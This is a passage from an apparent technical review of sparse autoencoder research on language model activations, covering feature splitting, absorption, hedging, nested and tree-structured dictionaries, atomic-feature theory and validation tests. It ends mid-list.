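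The other 879 features mostly represent information that the smaller dictionary already had. Swapping them in lowers the error further and, on average, also lowers L0. Some divide an old feature, which is what feature splitting usually means. For example, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary: one for its letters, one for its digits and one for encoded plain text. Other features resemble several old ones at once, as a blue-square feature would resemble both a blue feature and a square feature. The exact share of novel features depends on the similarity cut-off, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data. They used 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google.

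They then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 units and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

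The units explained 55% of the variance in the directions. A language model that saw descriptions of a feature's units picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that features in large dictionaries share simpler parts, though almost half of the variance remained unexplained, and a meta-SAE of another size might give different parts.

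But a feature with parts can still match a concept that people recognise. Encyclopedias have an entry for Einstein but not for "blue square", though both have parts. The meta-SAE tests whether a feature is simple, which is a separate question from whether people would list it.

### How a general feature acquires exceptions

The same arithmetic can damage a general feature even when no new features are added. Suppose a network represents the word *short* as the sum of two perpendicular directions, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. A dictionary with a feature for each direction reconstructs *short* with two activations of 1, for a total of 2. Training can instead point the "short" feature along the sum of both directions. That feature then reconstructs the word by itself with an activation of 1.41, and the "starts with S" feature does not activate.

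| Word | Accurate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| *snake* | "starts with S" = 1 | "starts with S" = 1 |
| *short* | "starts with S" = 1, "short" = 1 | "short" = 1.41 |

Both versions have two features and reconstruct both words exactly, but absorption lowers the loss by 0.59λ whenever *short* occurs. The general feature now means "starts with S, unless the word is *short*", so its recall has fallen while its precision is unchanged.

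Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first demonstrated this on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general one stopped responding when both were present.

For language models, they used the first letters of words, which give an unusually clear list of reference concepts. They trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to detect each letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe. In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, the feature for S reached an F score of 0.81. It responded to most words starting with S but not to *short*, which activated a different feature.

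The direction of the "short" feature was only slightly aligned with the probe for S (cosine similarity 0.12). That was about a fifth of the S feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the S direction. When the researchers switched it off, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of *short*. When they first removed the part of the feature that pointed towards S, switching it off had no significant effect. The model was therefore still using the information that the word starts with S, but the SAE had stored it in the "short" feature instead of the S feature.

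Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later used the same method to measure absorption on Gemma 2 2B. In a standard dictionary with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.49, and each letter was split among three features on average.

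Ordinary splitting can be relatively harmless compared with absorption. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lower-case *l* and another for words starting with a capital *L*. A user can easily identify both and add them together. An absorbed exception is harder to notice because the general feature looks right on most examples. This matters most when someone relies on a feature to catch every instance of something, such as bias in a model's answers.

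### Which features can coexist

Absorption is one consequence of a more general condition that Dorrell (2026) derives in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. Every pair of features must meet this condition, or some small change to the activations would lower the loss.

To apply the condition to a feature d, consider only the inputs on which d is off. If its direction is perpendicular to the others, it must be possible to weight these inputs so that every other feature has the same average activation as in the whole dataset. In other words, switching d off must not restrict what the other features can do. For directions at any angle, the condition is

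Σᵢ yᵢ zᵢⱼ = (1 − cos θⱼ) z̄ⱼ for every other feature j

Here i indexes the inputs on which d is off, and the weights yᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. The activation of feature j on input i is zᵢⱼ, the average of that activation over all the data is z̄ⱼ, and θⱼ is the angle between the directions of d and j.

A parent feature d, such as "dog", and its child j, such as "labrador", fail this condition. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the left side is zero under any weighting. The right side is zero only if cos θⱼ = 1, which would make the two features' directions identical. A dictionary that minimises this loss therefore can't contain both a complete "dog" feature and a separate "labrador" feature.

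Independent features pass the test easily. Text can be about dogs whether or not it is in French, so the "dog" feature covers its full range while the "French" feature is off, and vice versa.

Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" also pass if their directions are perpendicular and some inputs belong to no category. If every input is red, blue or green, each a third of the time, then every input that is not red is blue or green. The weights would have to give blue and green a share of one third each, but the shares must add up to one. The second condition solves this problem because colourless inputs can take the remaining third.

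Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into categories that don't overlap. Splitting replaces "dog" with a feature for each breed. Absorption keeps a feature for dogs other than labradors, and Dorrell treats this feature as one more narrow category.

The condition concerns small changes to a dictionary of fixed size, so it is compatible with the colour example. Separate colours and shapes can be stable while the dictionary has only six features, if some inputs lack a colour or a shape. A spare feature changes this. In the notation used above, Dorrell shows that a new feature can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on any input is longer than λ/2. The penalty shrinks each activation by λ/2, so a blue square has an error of λ/2 along each of two perpendicular directions, with a total length of 0.71λ. That is enough for a blue-square feature to lower the loss. (How far this continues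 in very wide dictionaries is a further matter.)

Dorrell tested the condition on a GPT-2 small dictionary with 24,576 features. On text like its training data, none of 14 million pairs of reasonably active features violated it, and none of 77 million pairs did when Dorrell included rarer features. The dictionary did produce violations in German, French and computer code, and when Dorrell applied it to some other layers of the network. For example, one feature responds to foreign words in English text. In French text it is active almost everywhere, so an ordinary grammatical feature for words like *as* and *like* becomes its child.

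No violations were found on familiar text, which supports the theory, but the test is lenient. A single token on which the child is active and the parent is off can be enough for a pair to pass, so a nearly perfect hierarchy may go undetected. The theory also describes idealised dictionary learning, without the limits of a real encoder. Its most useful implication is that the lack of a complete "dog" feature in a dictionary is no evidence that the network lacks a concept of dogs, because the loss would have removed the feature anyway.

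### When the dictionary is too small

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption leads to the opposite error, a kind of merge they call *hedging*. If the dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the one it learns includes part of the other's direction and matches neither.

Their simplest example has two perpendicular directions, which could stand for "dog" and "labrador", and a dictionary with room for one feature. Suppose 30% of inputs contain only the dog direction, 10% contain both, and the rest contain neither. If the feature points at an angle φ from "dog" towards "labrador", the average squared error is

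0.3 sin²φ + 0.1(1 − sin 2φ)

The first term comes from inputs with other dogs and the second from inputs with labradors. A pure "dog" feature, with φ = 0, has an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when tan 2φ = 2/3, which is an angle of about 17 degrees. So the wrong feature, at 17 degrees from "dog", reconstructs the data with 30% less error than the pure "dog" feature.

Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with one feature for two underlying features can mix their directions even when the two don't form a hierarchy. If the two tend to occur together, the SAE's feature includes some of the missing one's direction. If they tend to occur apart, it includes a negative amount of that direction. A strong sparsity penalty can sometimes prevent the first kind of mixing, but not the second, and it doesn't help when the features form a hierarchy. When the two were independent, the SAE's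 feature was correct.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
| Requires | a general and a specific feature | any correlation between features |
| Gets worse as the dictionary | grows | shrinks |
| Effect on a feature | exceptions | traces of other concepts |

Measuring hedging in a language model is harder because nobody has a list of the features it should contain. Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training, alongside an unchanged copy for comparison. If an old feature had contained part of a missing concept, its direction should shift once the concept has its own feature. They measured how much more the old directions shifted along the new ones than along random ones.

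On Gemma 2 2B, this measure was very high for dictionaries with up to about 4,000 features and much lower for larger ones, though still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. This is fairly direct evidence that existing features change when the dictionary grows, even if the added features are novel. It is weaker evidence about how badly hedging harms a typical feature, since the measure doesn't show whether a person would interpret the feature differently.

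### How many features should be active at once?

An analyst has to choose L0, the number of features active on each input, as well as the dictionary size. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to L0 because it generally falls as more features are used, much as adding units lowers training loss.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests the choice of L0 on artificial data in which 11 features are active on the average input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature was mixed with others that tended to occur with it, and the most common features were affected most. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct. In a simpler dataset with a true L0 of 2, even an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 mixed correlated features.

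Even with the right number of features, the wrong dictionary can have the lower error. Suppose the dictionary in the dog example has two features, "dog" and "lead", but only one can be active at a time. 30% of inputs contain only a dog, 10% contain a dog and a lead, and 5% contain only a lead. The true features reconstruct the single objects exactly but miss one object when both are present, so the average error is 0.1. If the "dog" feature tilts 17 degrees towards "lead", the error falls to 0.070, as before. Held-out reconstruction would therefore favour the tilted dictionary.

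When L0 and the dictionary size are both sufficient, a wrong dictionary no longer reconstructs the data better than the true one. It may still reconstruct the data equally well with fewer active features, as the absorption example shows. An analyst who compares dictionaries at the same L0 may then prefer the one with absorption, because it can use the activations it saves to reduce other errors.

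Setting L0 high to be safe doesn't work reliably either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an artificial test with 128 true features. One common type of SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 features active on each input, but only 23.4% with 50. *Sparse but Wrong* reports much less damage from an excessive L0, so the size of the effect probably depends on how the data vary. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot rank different ways of limiting activity by reconstruction alone.

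For real language models, no one knows the true L0, or whether there is one. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that features tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. The best average F scores came with an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second. They warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results also varied by letter. No setting matched the probes, which had the advantage of being trained on labels.

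### Keeping general and specific features together

If the standard loss removes general features, a different loss might preserve them. Bussmann and colleagues designed *Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, for this purpose. The dictionary contains several smaller dictionaries, each inside the next, and each must reconstruct the input without the features outside it. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

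Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes m.

Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one. For the word *short*, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if its S feature is active, because it misses only the direction for the word itself. If the S feature is inactive, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss, which is more than it saves when the sparsity penalty is small.

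On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features and compared the result with a standard SAE:

| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained in the network's activations | 72% | 70% |
| Variance in feature directions explained by a meta-SAE | 55% | 42% |

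The first three rows are for an L0 of 40, and the last is for dictionaries with 36,864 features. The nested SAE took about 50% longer to train. Its reconstruction was two percentage points worse, which is small compared with the reduction in absorption, but an analyst choosing by reconstruction would pick the standard SAE. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger nested dictionaries more weight in the loss, the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations improved, but absorption got worse.

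In their experiment on a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 features had one that responded to *she*, *her*, *girl* and female names. With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to *Lily*, which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for *Lily* and *Sue*, but also kept a general feature for female words that responded to both names.

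The nested design is less successful against other errors. Its smallest dictionary is narrow, so it can mix correlated features together, an error called hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Changing the weights of the nested dictionaries improved the balance, but both problems remained.

The Matryoshka SAE also showed no clear gain on a model trained to play chess, where researchers can compare features with known facts about the board. It did about as well as other designs at a low L0 and slightly worse at a high L0. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this network is small, so a high L0 uses up much of its capacity. Still, the test used a long list of reference concepts, and the advantage seen with first letters did not carry over.

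*Tree SAE* imposes the hierarchy directly. Each feature below the top level has a parent and can be active only when the parent is. Such a pair would violate Dorrell's condition under the standard loss, so *Tree SAE* also changes the loss to require the features at each level, together with those above, to reconstruct the input. On GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features, it matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka SAEs and a standard SAE. Its features were slightly more likely to share information with one another.

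The main drawback is that some features are dead, meaning they never become active, because their parent is rarely or never active. In one four-level model, 8% of the features at one level were dead. Moving dead features to parents that were active more often during training reduced the share almost to zero, but the paper still reports more dead features in general than in other designs.

The paper also shows that a parent and child can satisfy the activation rule without being related in meaning. One feature responded to words about time, such as *today*, *morning* and the days of the week. Whenever another feature, for words such as *Republican* and *Democrat*, was active, the time feature was too, but only barely. The paper therefore adds a second test of whether the directions of both features are close to that of the child's concept, as estimated by a probe. Tree SAEs had substantially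 more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs, though some of their own parent–child pairs still failed.

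## Do larger dictionaries settle on a fixed set of concepts?

If enlarging a dictionary only divided its features further, the units would depend on the analyst's computing power. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a language model's representations consist of a fixed set of basic parts, which they call atomic features, and that growing dictionaries recover more and more of them. Dorrell studied the standard loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and found almost the opposite, that with enough features a dictionary can reach the lowest possible loss by giving nearly every input its own feature. Both results are theorems, so the disagreement must come from their assumptions.

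### The atomic theory

The theory starts from one postulate. For every text x, the representation is

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each aᵢ is the direction of one atomic feature, or atom, and zᵢ(x) is its strength in text x, which can't be negative. No text has more than s atoms with a strength above zero. M may far exceed the number of dimensions, in which case the directions can't all be independent, but any 2s of them must be. This makes it possible to recover the strengths from the representation. If two different sets of strengths gave the same representation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s directions that added up to zero, which their independence rules out.

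Suppose another dictionary follows the same rules and reproduces every representation exactly. Peng and colleagues proved that if the data are rich enough, it needs at least as many active features as the atomic dictionary. If it is smaller, it must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. If it has the same size and the same s, it is the atomic dictionary, possibly with the features in a different order.

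Rich data must contain every set of s atoms together, with strengths that vary freely. For two atoms, this means the pairs of strengths mustn't all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. The proof depends on this variation because, when the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary freely, the representations spread over part of a plane, and a rival that uses two features at a time needs two features in that plane. This plane meets the plane of "blue" and "circle" only along the direction of "blue", so the rival must have a feature in that direction.

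Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M, and they reconstruct only approximately. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. The atoms that don't fit into a dictionary of K features have a total frequency of

T(K) = p_{K+1} + p_{K+2} + … + p_M

If the dictionary's squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it recovers every atom for which

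pᵢ ≥ C · T(K)

where C depends on neither K nor M. As K grows, T(K) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test. This theorem doesn't require every combination of atoms. It requires that each atom sometimes occurs without each other atom, and that strengths vary freely within the combinations that do occur.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for both. The word saves space until that person has to describe a tree on its own.

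The guarantee is fairly weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed grows only like the square root of K, so making the dictionary 100 times larger guarantees only about ten times as many. SAEs did much better in simulations with 4,096 atoms, eight active at a time. When the SAE could also use eight features at a time, about 95% of the features in smaller dictionaries had a close match in every larger one, judged by when they were active.

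A third theorem covers parents and children such as "dog" and "labrador", which break the rule that each atom must sometimes occur without the other. In a large enough dictionary, one feature will be active on almost the same inputs as the parent, and others on almost the same inputs as each child. Dorrell showed that such a pair can't coexist under the standard SAE loss, because absorption lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active features instead of penalising how strongly they activate, so switching off "dog" has no benefit once the limit leaves room for both features.

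### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on about 90 million texts, using two large embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, to turn each text into a single vector. They used nine dictionary sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, and increased the number of active features from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. The table gives the share of features whose direction matched that of a feature in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

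| Dictionary size | Gemini | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The number of persistent Gemini features rose from 303 to 2,974 and then to 15,881, as the recovery principle predicts. Persistent features also tended to be more common. The lower share at a dictionary size of 32,768 is partly due to chance in training, since two Gemini dictionaries of that size trained from different random starts shared only 54.5% of their directions.

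But a cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard. A "blue square" direction halfway between "blue" and "square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue", so it would count as a match. Comparing when features are active is stricter in this case. If three colours and three shapes are equally common, the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 59.7% of Gemini features and 66.4% of Nemotron features persisted when a match required a correlation of at least 0.7. That is still strong evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries replace all their features with narrower ones. By contrast, k-means clusters on the same texts simply became smaller as their number grew.

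Dictionaries with 16,384 features also shared between 26% and 59% of their directions when trained on different mixtures of the datasets. Principal components fitted to the same mixtures shared at most 15%, but they are a weak baseline because components with similar variances can rotate when the data change slightly.

The third test used categories with known parents and children: the first one or two letters of a word, the country and continent of a city, and the biological classification of a species. For each category, Peng and colleagues picked the best single feature on one part of the data and scored it on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features, so general categories did not become harder to detect as the dictionaries grew. No dictionary reliably detected continents until the researchers embedded questions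 such as "what continent is Paris in" instead of bare city names.

For words starting with *a*, the general feature seemed to disappear and come back. The table gives the recall of the best "starts with *a*" feature on three groups of words.

| Dictionary size | Active features | *ab-* | *ap-* | *as-* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

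In the middle dictionary, separate features for *ab-*, *ap-* and *as-* covered most of these words, and each pointed partly in the general *a* direction. Peng and colleagues had predicted this U-shape. But the largest dictionary also had four times as many active features, 128, and the dip vanished when they allowed the smaller dictionaries the same number. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. The example therefore supports their advice on choosing the number of active features more than it supports the idea that size alone brings a lost feature back.

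It might also explain the heavy absorption that Bussmann and colleagues measured in a dictionary of 65,536 features, since only 40 of those were active on the average input. This is uncertain because the features came from a language model's activations, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on such data.

The largest dictionaries also contain concepts that people would not list. One Gemini feature responds to the sentence on American food labels about a 2,000-calorie diet. In the same dictionary, the same feature is the best one for words starting with *ac-* and *ak-*.

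### One feature for every ray

Dorrell's argument for endless splitting generalises the blue-square example, in which one feature replaces two active features at a lower penalty. Repeating this for every input leads to a dictionary with one feature per input and one active feature at a time.

Inputs that lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant term can share a feature, so the dictionary needs only one feature per *ray*. Inputs very close to the constant term need none. Splitting can therefore stop early if the data lie on few rays. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 features on points arranged in a cross, only four features were ever active, one for each arm.

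Language data presumably lie on an enormous number of rays. Even the largest dictionaries of Peng and colleagues had only about one feature for every 685 texts, far from the limit that Dorrell describes.

| | Atomic theory | Ray result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on activity | a maximum number of active features | a penalty on the sum of their strengths |
| Dictionary size | smaller than the number of atoms | as large as the data require |
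| Data | combinations with freely varying strengths | any finite dataset |
| Outcome | common atoms persist | a feature for each ray is optimal |

### Colours and shapes again

The earlier example of three colours and three shapes shows why these assumptions matter. If every colour and shape has intensity 1, all blue squares have the same representation. The pairs of strengths then lie on a single line, so the data aren't rich. The nine combination features need only one active feature per input instead of two, and they are the kind of rival that the uniqueness theorem rules out for rich data.

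If the intensities vary independently, nine features used one at a time are no longer enough, as the earlier case of blue at 1 and square at 0.5 showed. The data still aren't strictly rich, because no input is both red and blue. But the recovery principle's weaker conditions hold, and they imply that an exact dictionary with six features, two active at a time, must contain the three colours and three shapes.

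A penalty on strengths gives a different answer for the same data. Suppose an analyst adds a "blue square" feature to the six. The input with blue at 1 and square at 0.5 now has two exact reconstructions:

- "blue" at 1 and "square" at 0.5, which add up to 1.5;
- "blue square" at 0.71 and "blue" at 0.5, which add up to 1.21.

Both use two features, so a limit on the number of active features doesn't favour the second. The penalty does, and a feature aimed exactly at this input would reduce the sum to 1.12. Varying intensities therefore preserve the separate concepts when the number of active features is limited, but the penalty still favours further splits.

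The atomic theory also rules out the enlarged dictionary by assumption. It requires any 2s features (here four) to be independent, but "blue", "square" and "blue square" all lie in one plane. SAE training doesn't enforce this requirement, so a trained dictionary with spare capacity may contain such redundant features even if the postulate is true of the network.

### Choosing the size by description length

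An analyst could instead stop enlarging the dictionary when it no longer gives a shorter description of the data. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare dictionaries with the same reconstruction error and choose the one whose activations take the fewest bits to send. A rough upper limit on the number of bits per input is

L0 × (B + log₂ K)

B is the number of bits for the strength of one active feature, and log₂ K is the number needed to identify which feature it is. A larger dictionary usually lowers L0 but requires more bits to identify each active feature.

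For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and B = 7, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the network's 768 activations directly would take 5,376. For the other extreme, a dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them, which gives about 2,006. The 25,000-feature dictionary still has the shortest description, but it loses 7% of the variance in the activations, while the two alternatives lose none.

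Their experiment with handwritten digits is more convincing. It compared dictionaries with equal error on test images, so reconstruction error could not have distinguished between them. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes. Larger dictionaries had features that resembled whole digits, and smaller ones had dots and fragments.

Minimising description length can also prevent splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, always at the same strength. The analyst can encode them as they are, or replace them with three exclusive features for A alone, B alone, and both together. If A and B are independent, the original two features take 0.938 bits per input and the three exclusive ones take 0.954, so splitting makes the description longer. If 8% of inputs contain both, the original two still take 0.938 bits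 but the three exclusive ones take only 0.685, so splitting makes it shorter.

By this method of counting, the colours and shapes at fixed intensities take fewer bits to encode as nine combinations than as six separate features. If all nine combinations are equally common, they take 4.5 bits per input, compared with 5.5 for the separate features. The code treats each feature as a separate yes-or-no question, so it wastes bits on colours that can't occur together. Counting the bits needed to send the dictionary would penalise the combinations for their three extra features, but those bits are negligible in a large dataset.

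A different code can favour general concepts. If the sender first reports whether an input contains an animal, and only then whether the animal is a bird, the message is always shorter than with separate features for birds and other animals. So which dictionary is best by description length depends on which code the analyst allows.

### Concepts without natural parts

Several language models represent some concepts as continuous shapes, such as a loop for the days of the week and a curve for years. Researchers call such a shape a *feature manifold*. An SAE can cover a manifold with many narrow features, each active on a short stretch of it, but no number of features is obviously correct.

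Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the dictionary as a budget. If concept i occurs with frequency pᵢ and has nᵢ features, training should choose the nᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = K

where Lᵢ is the loss on that concept. If every concept is simply present or absent, one feature is enough for each, and a growing dictionary learns concepts in order of frequency. This agrees with the recovery principle. But if more features keep reducing the loss on a common manifold, they may be worth more there than on a rare concept that still has none.

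Let pᵢ be proportional to i^−(1+α), and let the loss on each concept fall as n^−β. When β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to K. When β is smaller, it grows only as

K^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many concepts. A single manifold can be enough to keep the number of concepts found far below the number of features. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

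Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. They suggest α could be between 0.5 and 0.7, based on how quickly feature frequencies fall with rank in dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. But the exponents they measured, 0.57 and 0.74, correspond to 1 + α in their formula, which would make α negative and the problem harmless. They doubt that the frequencies of learned features reflect those of the underlying concepts.

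Their experiments with artificial manifolds are more encouraging. When all points lay at the same distance from the centre, SAEs kept lowering their loss by adding narrower features, using thousands for some manifolds. When the distance varied, as it would for a concept that can be strong or weak, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension.

Trained SAEs may stop splitting features well before Dorrell's theory predicts, and a likely reason is that the theory leaves out a limit on the encoder. The encoder switches a feature on when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. A high threshold selects a short arc of a circle if every point has the same strength, but if strengths vary, it misses weak points in the middle of the arc and admits strong ones from outside it.

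Features that cover a manifold finely should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found few such features in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In one with about 262,000 features, they looked at the features that had a nearly identical neighbour, and in each case that neighbour was dead. A vision model had many more near-duplicates, although these may have been plain copies.

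Features can also cover a manifold coarsely. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much of a manifold's variance a few well-chosen features could explain. Ideally, a manifold that lies in three dimensions would need only three features, all active together, but the explained variance kept rising well beyond that number. When the manifold represented calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that were active for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

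Peng and colleagues reply that manifolds are compatible with atoms. They took twelve month-related features from their largest Gemini dictionary and, using only the features' strengths, recovered the shape formed by the dates of the year. They chose the features by inspection, so this shows only that such a set exists. The result is also hard to distinguish from what Bhalla and colleagues describe, since twelve months can be twelve atoms or twelve stretches of one continuous year.

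### Counting the features that one concept uses

The two accounts of the months differ in what should happen when the dictionary grows. If months are atoms, a larger dictionary should keep the same twelve features, active on the same dates. It may add features for particular holidays, but it shouldn't need them to reconstruct the ordinary passage of the year. If the features are stretches of a continuous year, a larger dictionary should replace them with more, shorter ones. Under a penalty on strengths, the ray result predicts a more extreme change, in which features also combine the date with the rest of the text (one might represent football results in early March) and fewer are active at once.

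We could therefore decide between these accounts by counting the features needed to explain a fixed share of one concept's variance, and repeating the count as the dictionary grows. Bhalla and colleagues' method gives this count, but they averaged the results over different SAE designs and did not track it across dictionary sizes. Peng and colleagues tracked features across sizes, but they looked for matching features and for the best single feature for each category, which would not reveal a growing number of narrow features alongside it.

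Measuring which features occur together would help to interpret the result. Bhalla and colleagues fit a model that estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to be active together, after allowing for how common each feature is and for its links to all the others. These links should be positive between features that jointly describe a manifold and negative between features that divide it into stretches. If the links became more negative as the number of features rose, that would suggest the features were dividing the manifold into ever finer stretches.

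The experiment should test both a limit on the number of active features and a penalty on their strengths, because the theorems predict different results for each. Under the limit, the number of active features must stay the same at every dictionary size. Otherwise the larger dictionary might seem to have brought back a general feature when the extra active features caused its return, as with the words starting with *a*.

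## Do good reconstruction and repeatable results show that features are real?

A feature that persists as a dictionary grows may still not correspond to anything the network has learned. Researchers who trust a dictionary usually argue that it reconstructs the network's activations well or that another training run finds the same features. They can check whether good reconstruction is evidence of real features by building data from known features, or by replacing part of the dictionary or the network with random numbers. To check repeatability, they can train many dictionaries and compare them.

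### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, giving each one 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They compared every true direction with the closest learned one.

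When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 43%. Explained variance therefore did not show that TopK had found about five times as many true features as the others.

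The SAEs mostly recovered the most common features, because an SAE can miss most of the features with little loss in reconstruction accuracy. Feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 316,000 to one in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the rarest 57% account for only 1.4%.

But rarity can't be the whole explanation. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features rather than the number on each input, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

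Reconstruction can still help an analyst choose between SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on a benchmark with correlated features, and measured recovery by the average similarity between true features and the closest learned ones:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
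| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. At an L0 (average number of active features) of 20, ranking the methods by reconstruction gives the same order as ranking them by feature recovery. When L0 differs, methods with similar reconstruction can differ widely in recovery. BatchTopK with 100 active features explains almost as much variance as TopK with 20, but recovers the features much less well.

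In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found a more extreme case in a tiny network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. Raising the SAE's L0 from 4 to 13 cut the reconstruction error to about a thirtieth, but the share of features recovered fell from 100% to 11%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because when Bal retrained the SAE with an L0 of 13 under stricter numerical settings, it recovered 18 of the 22 features (82%).

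Bal's more useful finding is that a learned feature can lie on the same axis as a concept without ever responding to it. The network had placed some pairs of concepts at opposite ends of the same axis, and the better SAE learned one feature for each of these axes. The feature's activation can't be negative, so it responded to the concept at one end but not to the one at the other. The usual measure ignores the sign, so by that measure the SAE had recovered both concepts, with a similarity above 0.999.

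### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs score when their training is restricted. They trained three versions with 73,728 features each on Gemma 2 2B. The first had decoder directions fixed at random. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder, so adjusting a feature's threshold was the only way training could change when it switched on.

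They tested the results in four ways. Besides explained variance, they measured

- *interpretability*: one language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it, where guessing would give 0.5;
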